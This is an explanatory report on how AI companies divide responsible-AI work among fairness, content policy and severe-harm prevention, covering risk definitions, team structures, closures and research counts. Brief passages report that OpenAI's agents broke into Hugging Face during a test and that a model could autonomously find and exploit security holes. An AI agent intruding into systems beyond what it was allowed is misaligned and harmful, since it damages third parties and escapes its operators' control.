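# How companies divide responsible-AI work between fairness, content policy and severe harms

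## What do companies mean by responsible AI, and what counts as a severe harm?

Responsible artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual name for a company's organised effort to find, reduce and answer for harms from the AI systems it builds or uses. One employee may test a recruitment tool for bias against women, while another drafts rules on what a chatbot may tell a teenager and a third checks whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon. No company appears to publish what it spends on each of these jobs, so outsiders have to infer the division from staffing, research papers, pre-release tests and the rules for approving a release. This is harder because companies and researchers use "responsible AI", "safety" and "severe harm" inconsistently.

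### Three kinds of work

Fairness work means finding and reducing unjustified differences in how a system treats or portrays groups of people. In a well-known health care case, researchers found that an algorithm already in use under-referred Black patients. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) includes this finding among the studies that gave rise to the field of AI ethics, along with work on discrimination in face analysis and search engines. The field later gained its own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Fairness staff take from this research the view that harm depends on where and how people use a system, not on the model alone.

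Content policy covers the rules on what a system may produce or discuss, such as hate, sexual material or self-harm, and the enforcement of those rules. It grew out of the moderation of online platforms, where companies wrote rules for what users could post and paid reviewers to apply them. A chatbot's text comes from the company's own product, so the rules have to cover the model as well as the customer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has rules for both. It restricts the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and watches for violations after release, Fortune (2025) reported. It also publishes a rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models*. The Model Spec is only partly content policy,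 since OpenAI also uses it to keep models faithful to what people intend, a concern that comes from AI safety research.

The third strand, the prevention of severe harm, grew out of that research. Severe harm can for now mean death or serious injury to many people, or damage of comparable scale. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even where defences are strong and no human directs the attack. The company rated this capability "Critical", the top level on its scale, which obliged it to put stronger safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that reduces harm from a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its outputs or limiting who has access. The people who devised such ratings come from a community that Silva and Oduro, following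 earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues, describe as researchers on alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance. They share a concern with catastrophic risk and built their field mostly outside universities.

### Two terms that change meaning

A study of "responsible AI" may not cover all three of fairness, content policy and severe harms. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people from 13 companies about what leads a firm to invest in responsible AI. A footnote limits the term to fair machine learning, AI ethics and algorithmic bias. The researchers acknowledge that the term caused problems even within those limits. An interviewee at a manufacturer with more than 50,000 employees said that fairness and privacy are well known and get "great traction", while accountability, transparency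 and effects on labour are "murkier".

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) defined responsible AI much more broadly. They reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and treated fairness, explainability, accountability, privacy and security, accessibility, ethics and safety as parts of one subject. Their search terms included "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. But they included only studies in which researchers had interviewed, surveyed or observed people at work, which excluded papers that only test a model for dangerous abilities.

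When Wang and colleagues report that companies give responsible AI too few resources, they mean work on fairness and ethics. Their interviews provide no evidence about whether the same companies also neglect the prevention of severe harm. The wider sense of responsible AI, which includes that prevention, is better for studying how companies divide their effort, because the narrow sense leaves out one side of the division.

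The meaning of "AI safety" also varies. For their study of research papers, Silva and Oduro define it as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They define AI ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions, and they assign each paper to just one of the two classes. OpenAI uses "safety" much more broadly. In November 2026, its *Safety* news page included items on new protections for teenagers, the disruption of covert influence operations, the Model Spec and a tool for stopping runaway AI workloads. A company that reports growth in its "safety" staff may therefore have hired biosecurity specialists, child-protection reviewers or both.

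### Where companies and lawmakers set the bar

Most of what outsiders know about severe harm comes from documents that developers write about themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for what safeguards or limits on release are required when a model has dangerous capabilities. A system card is published with a model and describes the developer's tests and safeguards. A first-party evaluation is a test reported by the model's developer, and a third-party evaluation is a test carried out by someone else.

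OpenAI has made its definition of the most serious harms more specific. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". This included existential risk, the risk to humanity's survival. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced "many individuals" with thousands of people dead or gravely injured.

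California then put a much lower figure into law. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury among more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) reports that the governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto of a stricter predecessor, and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish the kind of framework they had previously written voluntarily. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it covers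 perhaps five to eight companies.

| Definition | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta framework (December 2023) | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes existential risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Separate criteria decide which capabilities the company tracks |
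| California Legislature, SB 53 (September 2025) | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, involving listed conduct by the model |

The conditions in the last cell of the table narrow the Californian definition considerably. The deaths or losses must arise from a single incident, according to a later California Assembly committee analysis, and the model must have done one of the things on a set list. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarises the list, which includes expert-level help in creating or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, and crimes such as murder.

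If a model acting without supervision attacked a hospital network and 200 patients died, the death toll would be four times California's threshold but well short of the thousands in OpenAI's own definition. OpenAI deals with this gap by keeping two sets of rules. The second, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to meet Californian and European law. It uses the lower figures and says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's paraphrase of the Californian law mentions more than 50 "fatalities", and Brookings also mentions only deaths, but the statute counts serious injuries too, so an attack that blinded 60 people and killed nobody would qualify.

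Size alone does not bring a danger under OpenAI's closest watch either. For a capability to become a "Tracked Category", which the company measures at each major release, OpenAI requires five things:

- a causal path to severe harm that somebody can identify;
- a way to measure the capability;
- a realistic scenario that reaches the severity threshold;
- an outcome that is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
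- harm that is felt at once or that nobody can feasibly remedy.

On a plain reading, biased hiring fails the fourth test no matter how many people it affects, because employers discriminated long before 2021. OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the most serious risks should get attention in proportion to their magnitude, and says its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

OpenAI's handling of persuasion shows how much these criteria can matter. The company tracked its models' ability to persuade people until April 2025, when it dropped the category because, it said, persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. It now handles the risk as content policy, through terms of service and monitoring. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi, grants that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society at large but denies that this excuses the company. This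 objection has merit, because the old framework's top level described content strong enough to move almost anyone to act, and such a capability could plausibly injure thousands, even if everyday propaganda does not. OpenAI has since listed manipulation as a systemic risk in its document for regulators, so it treats the same danger as a severe risk there and as a matter for usage rules elsewhere. Even in that document, it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

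The definitions may change again. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to connect safeguards across training and release.

### Four properties that people run together

A "severe" harm can be one that is terrible for the person who suffers it, or one that affects a great many people. People often also take the word to imply something about timing, and think of bias as a current problem and catastrophe as a future one. It helps to ask separately how bad the harm is for each victim, how many victims there are, how probable it is, and whether it is already happening. The table gives rough judgements of four harms on each of these scales.

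| Harm | Severity for each victim | Number of victims | Probability | Already happening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Lost work and income, seldom physical injury | Potentially very many, as one tool can screen applicants for many employers | High wherever a biased tool is in use | Yes |
| Chatbot conversations about suicide | Up to death | Many conversations; the number of deaths to which a chatbot contributes is uncertain | Low in any one conversation, high across a large user base | Yes |
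| Sexualised deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) | Humiliation and distress, sometimes lasting | Many, usually one at a time | High | Yes |
| Pandemic weapon made with AI help | Death or grave illness | Thousands to millions | Unknown and disputed | No known case |

Only the pandemic weapon belongs to the severe-harm strand, and it has the largest possible toll. OpenAI writes of "millions of deaths" from a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. The harms in the other three rows can also be large. If a hiring tool screens ten million applicants and wrongly rejects one in a hundred, it harms 100,000 people, 2,000 times California's threshold of 50, though none of them dies. A death after a conversation with a chatbot is as complete a loss as a death in an epidemic. If sixty people died this way in a year, after sixty separate conversations, the total would exceed 50,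 but the law's definition would still not apply because the deaths came from separate incidents.

Silva and Oduro go much further, arguing that whoever defines catastrophe decides whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias, and that the accumulated effects of anti-Black racism should count as catastrophe. They also link the AI safety movement to eugenics, relying on a genealogy by Gebru and Torres. Their observation about definitions doesn't depend on that genealogy, and the single-incident rule supports it. But a law that makes companies assess and report particular dangers needs events that somebody can date and attribute, and a harm outside SB 53 may still fall under other rules. Companies can also include discrimination in their frameworks, as the same paper notes NVIDIA and Cohere do.

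Probability is where the comparison gets hard. A simple way to combine three of the properties is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × number of victims × severity for each victim

Suppose there are two cases in which every victim dies, so severity is equal. In the first, 50 people almost certainly die each year in separate incidents. In the second, a weapon that would kill a million people has a one in 1,000 chance of being used in a given year. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, twenty times that of the first case. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll is 10, a fifth of the first case's. There is no record of past events that would show which probability is closer to the truth. The definitions do not settle it either, because California's requires only that a risk be "foreseeable and material" and OpenAI's that it be "plausible". Severity is also hard to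 compare when victims suffer different harms, because the formula needs a rate of exchange between lost jobs and lost lives, and none of these documents gives one.

Work on severe harms already includes present-day problems. OpenAI based Astra's rating on what the model could do in September 2026. Earlier that summer, the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The intrusion was real, and staff who work on catastrophic risk had to deal with it, though no deaths or billion-dollar losses were reported. Fairness staff also spend much of their time on harm that has not happened yet, such as when they test a hiring tool before launch so that it never turns anyone away unfairly.

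## How do companies organise this work, and who answers for which harm?

A company that has decided which harms it cares about must also decide who looks for them and who can delay a product because of them. These are usually different people. In interviews, staff who measure harm mostly say that someone else decides what to do about it, and that this person is also responsible for launching on time.

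Companies tend to combine four arrangements: a central office, a hub with specialists in the product teams, a review board, and separate owners for different risks.

### Four ways to divide the work

A central office writes rules for the whole company, builds shared tools and advises product teams. Some of these offices are grouped with legal and policy staff. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found others inside product and engineering divisions, among the people who run the company's machine-learning infrastructure. A team there can add a fairness measure to the platform engineers use to compare two versions of a product, so that the measure appears beside the business figures by default.

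But a central office rarely owns a product. One interviewee, whose team had its own managers, engineers and designers, said, "We had all of that stuff, but we didn't have a product." The team had to find products to work on, and such teams often end up working with colleagues who already care about ethics and have time to spare. The office cannot delay a release without an executive's support, and executives may cut it when money is short.

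In the hub model, the central office keeps the rules and tools but places specialists in the product teams, where they hear about plans while changes are still easy to make. A specialist may report to the hub, to the product manager or to both. If the product manager writes the specialist's performance review, the specialist has a reason not to delay the launch. The terms of these placements also tend to be loosely defined. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team's last few placements had begun at different stages of development, with different access and resources. Some companies have tried to fix this with a named contact for each product team, written working agreements and shared performance targets.

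A review board is a group of senior people from several departments who examine a product before release, and the board can have formal power to delay that release. At the better-organised companies in the same study, named people had to approve a product at each of several checkpoints. Senior leaders read the test reports closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers insisted on essential changes before release and gave lower priority to changes that would take longer.

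Boards of this kind seem to have become more common. They were still unusual in late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), but Deng and colleagues found steering committees and oversight boards in several recent studies. Their weakness is that they often meet late and depend on documents written by the team under review. When staff are short of time, they can end up writing those documents only to meet the requirement.

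Large companies also give different risks to different teams. Lawyers handle privacy, a security team handles break-ins, a trust and safety team enforces content rules, and a developer of advanced models may have another team for weapons and cyberattacks. Each has its own chain of command, and their powers differ. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers treated a "no" from the legal team as final, but most could choose whether to act on the fairness team's advice.

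Separate ownership works when a harm clearly belongs to one team, but other harms can be passed between teams. An interviewee who raised algorithmic fairness at work told Rakova and colleagues that the usual response was "Whose job is this?" OpenAI raised a similar question when it moved persuasion from its severe-risk rules to its usage rules, because responsibility for the harm changed even though the model's abilities had not.

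### One product on its way to release

A jobs website that plans to add a chat assistant, for example, could face all three kinds of harm. The assistant would suggest vacancies, help people write applications and talk with users who may have been out of work for months. It would run on a language model that the company buys from a developer. The assistant might steer women away from well-paid jobs, respond badly to a user who mentions suicide or, because of the underlying model, help somebody make a biological weapon.

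The product manager first files a description of the plan. Legal and policy staff mark it as high-risk because it affects people's access to work, so it goes through the formal release process. The lawyers also tell the engineers which data they must not use, including users' gender. Excluding gender guards against direct discrimination but makes unequal results for men and women harder to measure, so the fairness testers write pairs of CVs that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name. The CVs with women's names bring up fewer engineering jobs.

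The testers have little time to find out why. The applied scientist who described the loose placements once joined a major product before its launch and was told "You have 3 months before we ship" and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company already had ethics guidelines and a release procedure.

The suicide risk is easier to deal with. The trust and safety team decides that the assistant must stop giving job advice and offer a helpline, and it can use a filter that the central office already supplies to other products. The website's staff don't test for the worst possible harm, help with biological weapons, and instead rely on the tests reported in the developer's system card.

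Correcting the gap in job suggestions would take six weeks, and the company wants to launch the website in early January, when many people look for work. If the company has only a central office, the office sends its findings to the product manager, who can launch anyway. A specialist inside the product team might have caught the problem in the first month, when a fix took days, but would still need the product manager to agree to a delay. A review board could hold back the full launch and allow a trial with 50,000 users while the engineers work on the fix. If each risk has its own owner, the lawyers could stop the launch if the gap looked like unlawful employment discrimination. If they judged it lawful, the fairness finding would only be advisory.

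Recommender systems are software that chooses which jobs, products or videos to show people. The fairness team typically first gets involved with such a system after launch, according to Yan and colleagues. Some problems will appear only then, because the suggestions change as people click on them. But by that point the team's knowledge of the design may be out of date, and the engineers who could fix a problem are busy keeping the system running.

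### How much authority and time the staff have

Eleven of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of another job, and 14 worked on it alone. The interviewees came from 19 organisations, and 21 were based in the United States. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for the work in performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go live.

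The researchers later discussed their early findings with 13 small groups at a machine-learning conference. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to oversight committees and board members, to have a veto that no other consideration could override. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto doesn't show what most staff want, but it fits what the interviewees said about who made the decisions.

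By 2023 many companies had created formal responsible-AI roles, but these carried little power. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023, 18 of them at firms with at least 80,000 employees. The interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One said of a fairness measure that the team had built into the company's testing platform, "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is ..." Many had little idea how product teams reached their final decisions.

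Some of them thought this was right. The applied scientist with three months to work disliked the compromises, but said product managers were the right people to decide because they also had to weigh cost and usefulness. Others worried about losing their jobs, and several lost them before or after the interview. One said the company had laid off a senior ethics employee and then informally asked the interviewee to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

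*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a qualitative study, reported similar findings. Ethics workers relied on influence and personal charisma because they had no formal structure to support them, and they took a personal risk when they pushed for change. The risk could be particularly acute for people from marginalised backgrounds.

People in these jobs may overstate how powerless they are, and researchers found many of them through personal contacts and referrals. The evidence from Yan and colleagues is useful because it comes from engineers instead. They interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 said they spent 10% or less of their time on fairness and more than half on building and checking models. The paper appeared in 2025, but the interviews took place over three weeks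 in 2022. The sample is small and the figures are estimates, though engineers speaking to fairness researchers had little reason to understate the time they spent on fairness.

Most engineers were neutral about spending more time on fairness. One said they would normally just remove a single feature from a model if the fairness team asked, but anything that took a lot of work needed a broader discussion. The engineers also complained that the fairness team's advice came late, used terms they did not know and sometimes referred to designs they had already changed. They liked working with the legal team, which joined at the start and gave clear reasons. A veto would not have solved these problems, and a fairness team that used one on the basis of an outdated design would soon have lost support.

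The review by Deng and colleagues covers 161 papers over a longer period. In studies up to about 2022, responsible-AI work usually depended on individual advocates, and some developers came across bias only by chance. Studies from 2023 onwards describe engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts who do this work as their job, often with a set procedure for fairness testing. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the papers report that companies often give the work a lower priority than other AI development, and even the newest papers report large gaps in staffing. Start-ups find it even harder to prioritise the work.

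Part of this shift may come from how researchers find people. Ahlawat and colleagues searched LinkedIn profiles for headings such as "AI ethics" and "responsible AI", which finds people who already have the title. Only five of their 26 interviewees were contractors or volunteers, compared with 11 volunteers in 2019, but the two samples are too different to show a trend. The change in job titles and procedures is better supported because it appears in many studies with different methods, though there is much less evidence of a matching gain in authority.

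None of these interview studies set out to sample the people who test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. Those staff may have more authority than the people interviewed, or they may have just as little.

### Banks give fairness teams a duty but no veto

American lenders have run this kind of programme far longer than technology companies. Federal law has banned discrimination in housing loans since 1968 and in other credit since the 1970s, and lenders have used scoring formulas for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside suppliers and regulators about how the programmes work. Every interviewee at an institution covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending unit.

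The unit must make sure that the lender doesn't use characteristics such as race to make decisions. It must also prevent what lawyers call disparate impact, which means leaving a protected group worse off without a legitimate business need. Staff first rate each model by risk, and do more testing on models that come closer to deciding who gets a loan. They then review the model's inputs, which some lenders sort into three lists. Red inputs are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear connection with creditworthiness.

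Models in the highest risk class are also tested for disparate impact. If the test shows a gap, many units look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. The most common method is to remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

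Many lenders also separate the testing unit from the people who build the models, and some do so strictly. At these lenders, only the testers may see customers' race or sex, so that nobody can use it in a model. At some firms, the modellers may not see the test results either. One engineer said that modellers would "just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. Another engineer left a company partly because of this arrangement. Some lenders now let modellers run an automatic bias check while they work, and one of them limits the number of runs, because a modeller with enough attempts could work out the hidden data.

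The testers are independent, but the business side decides whether to use the fairer model. An executive may reject it as too expensive, as long as the business accepts the legal risk. Many firms accept almost no loss of performance. On a measure of how well a model separates people who default from people who repay, some modellers would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 if the original scored 0.5. An outside supplier asked why a lender that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it ages, before retraining it, would not accept the same loss to reduce discrimination.

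Even so, these units have two advantages over the technology staff. The lender has to test, so the unit doesn't need to find a friendly product manager. A refusal to act on a finding also leaves a record, because when a lender wants to launch a model with a known gap, its staff often write a memo for regulators that lists the tests, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. The job-site manager in the imagined case could ignore a finding without writing anything down.

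The review by Deng and colleagues seems to contradict this account. It cites a few studies in finance, recruitment and health care in which organisations formally required fairness testing but gave it little support, so staff still improvised. Supervision may explain much of the difference. Agencies that oversee lenders inspect them whether or not anyone has complained, while the federal agency for employment discrimination mostly waits for complaints. But the lending study did not include smaller institutions, and its interviewees may have wanted to make their work look good.

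The lending model also has gaps. One engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups. A unit that exists to satisfy examiners can also lose work when they stop asking for it. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises many lenders, removed disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination, although courts have consistently read the underlying law as covering it.

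### Who owns each strand at the largest developers

The largest developers' published rules set out the chain of command most clearly for severe harms. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework assigns severe harms to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group recommends safeguards, and company leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release.

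Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided together whether a model was safe enough to release. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same year, leaves the decision on cyber, chemical and biological risks to a leadership team, after specialists have reviewed the evidence. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers such cases to internal councils, including one for the safety of highly capable AI and another for responsibility more broadly.

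Microsoft comes closest to the hub model. Its Office of Responsible AI reviews sensitive uses and writes a standard that includes fairness goals, while product divisions have their own responsible-AI leads. A council under the company's president and chief technology officer oversees the programme. Executives make the decisions about the most dangerous capabilities under a separate framework.

It is harder to find out who is responsible for fairness and content policy at the other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have teams that write and enforce usage rules, and Meta has a large operation for the content on its platforms. Their frameworks for severe harm do not name anyone responsible for fairness because they do not cover it. The published rules do not show whether bias testers at these companies report to a powerful manager.

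### Closures and moves since 2022

Companies have also changed these structures often. The table lists seven well-known cases.

| Date | Team | Mandate | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Find bias and other harms in Twitter's own algorithms | Twitter dismissed nearly the whole team; no known successor |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Help product teams apply the company's principles | Microsoft closed the team; the Office of Responsible AI remained |
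| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Fairness and other harms in Meta's AI systems | Most staff moved to generative AI products, others to AI infrastructure |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Keep control of AI systems more capable than people | Other research teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, mission alignment | Explain the company's mission to staff and the public | Other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Test models for severe-harm capabilities | Disputed: the Financial Times says OpenAI disbanded the team, and OpenAI denies it |
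| September 2026 | Google DeepMind, responsibility team (about 90 people) | Test for CBRN risks and study the psychological effects of chatbots | Google's global affairs department |

A team can lose its resources long before it closes. The news site Platformer reported that Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven by late 2022. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune's sources said in 2024 that the team never received close to that amount.

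Companies disbanded fairness and ethics teams first, in 2022 and 2023, and teams for severe or long-term risks from 2024. This order does not show that fairness work lost more. Twitter dismissed its staff, but Meta and OpenAI moved most of theirs to other teams, and someone who still tests for bias in a product team is doing fairness work. Only a few of the teams have public headcounts. The mission alignment team does not fit neatly into any strand, and Google's team covers both severe and everyday harms.

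The list is also more likely to include teams whose names journalists recognise. A company that leaves 30 content reviewer posts unfilled may not announce it. Companies may therefore have cut content-policy work even though no dedicated content-policy team appears in the table.

Google's transfer of its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind is the most recent case and in some ways the hardest to judge. The team assesses the risks of the company's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. The move came after Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, became its head in August 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported. He answers directly to Alphabet's chief executive,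 according to 赵, in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The same article says that the new flagship Gemini model was already months behind schedule and that Google wanted to turn research into products faster.

Moving the testers away from a division in a hurry to release could protect them, much as banks protect theirs. But their new department also handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports concern inside the company that the team will lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a fear about the team's access to the models. The bank comparison makes that fear reasonable, because a lender's firewall keeps customer data from the people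 who build models, but testers can still examine the models, and outside examiners check the result.

These are predictions, and nobody seems to have measured the effects of any of the seven changes. A company could measure them with fairly simple records, such as how many problems its testers found per launch, how many it fixed before release and how often it postponed a launch. Without such records, outsiders can only compare when events happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as the reported change to the Preparedness team, but the timing alone is no evidence that one led to the other.

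Moving staff to another department probably makes it harder for them to find out what product teams are planning. Most of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed depended on personal relationships for this information, and staff who move have to rebuild those relationships. Google's testers will need them to get early access to models from a division they no longer belong to.

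## How is published research divided among the kinds of harm?

Research papers are the easiest part of responsible-AI work for outsiders to count, because each one states its date, authors and subject. Recent counts suggest that research labelled "safety" has grown very quickly and that large AI companies now publish little on bias. But few of the safety papers deal specifically with catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons, so the growth in safety research is weak evidence that companies have moved their effort from fairness to severe harms.

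### What five companies publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

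The researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "evaluation", which removed about half of the papers. A language model then read the titles and abstracts of the rest, accepted 1,178 papers as research on safety and reliability, and put each into one of eight categories, including alignment (making a model act as people intend), testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and privacy and security. The paper names three different OpenAI models for this labelling in different places and does not report that people checked the labels, so small differences in category size mean little.

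Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. After this adjustment, the companies have 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities have 3,578. Safety and reliability accounts for about 16% of the company papers and 12% of the university papers.

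Google, including DeepMind, has 969 of the 1,527 company papers and Microsoft has 369. Meta and OpenAI have 64 each, and Anthropic has 62. Any average across the five companies therefore mostly describes Google. Meta's figure is probably too low, because the researchers did not collect papers from its website as they did for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Within safety and reliability, the companies concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their output in both has accelerated. Google also publishes a noticeable amount on privacy and security. Policy research and studies of products already in use have been a low priority throughout. Content policy has no category of its own, and the researchers found only four papers in the collection on moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely.

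Strauss and colleagues also found that company research on bias had declined, and they even claim that only academic researchers now pay attention to it. They give no figures for the decline. Total publications also appear to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, so papers on many subjects would have become rarer.

Companies also increasingly saw bias, according to the same paper, as part of the model's personality that they could correct before release, rather than as a statistical difference in how a product treats people. A classifier that allows only one label per paper could easily file such work under alignment. The decline is probably real, since it fits the closure of fairness teams in 2022 and 2023, but it may be smaller than the paper implies.

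OpenAI's website shows a similar imbalance in vocabulary. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of the company, found that as of July 2025, only seven of the 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the text. Mentions of "safe" and "safety" peaked at nearly 700 in a year, while mentions of "ethics" stayed in single digits. This is a crude measure, because an article can report on discrimination without using the word "ethics".

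### Harm after release

In a separate keyword search, Strauss and colleagues looked for papers on high-stakes uses and risks of AI products, such as medical advice and misinformation. They found 67 papers from companies (4% of the companies' research on generative AI) and 217 from universities (6% of theirs).

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Share that also count as safety and reliability research |
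|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 67 and 217, presumably because some papers match two searches.

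These percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including those on making models faster or better at mathematics. The research group's own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), mistakenly treats them as shares of safety papers when it claims that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs address only pre-deployment concerns, a figure the paper does not support.

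The keyword search is also rough. Only 18% of the finance papers count as safety and reliability research, so most of the others probably use models for financial tasks without studying a harm. The medical keywords the paper lists are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a study of patients who consult a chatbot.

Companies published nearly as many papers on accuracy as the universities did, despite having fewer than half as many papers overall. Without accuracy, the difference between the two groups is clearer, with rates of roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities. Accuracy is also the subject in the table with the most obvious value to a company, because customers stop using a product that gives wrong answers. The universities published more than six times as many papers on misinformation as the companies did.

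Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them. By then, the chatbot company Character.ai was facing lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them.

Few of the subjects in the table come close to a company's definition of severe harm. The 4% figure therefore suggests that companies publish little about harm to the people who use their products, but it is not evidence that they prefer to study catastrophes.

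### Safety overtakes ethics at conferences

Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. The counts do not separate company papers from university papers.

A language model first sorted the papers into ethics, safety, general reliability and everything else. A second model then reread the 8,374 ethics and safety candidates and kept those in which that concern was a main goal or was as important as another. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

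Safety accounted for 34 papers (0.5% of the total) in 2020, 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 (6.0%) over the same period, so safety overtook it in 2025.

The conferences almost tripled in size during this period, and ethics research grew at roughly the same rate. Safety research therefore grew without an overall fall in ethics research, although the share of ethics research at the seven machine-learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

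Safety's lead over ethics in 2025 was 69 papers, but it depends on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those from Roytburg and Miller's earlier study of co-authorship between ethics and safety researchers. The two sets of labels mostly matched on ethics. But Silva and Oduro counted most work on general reliability separately, so they classed as safety only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had put in that category. Under the broader definition, safety would probably have overtaken ethics sooner.

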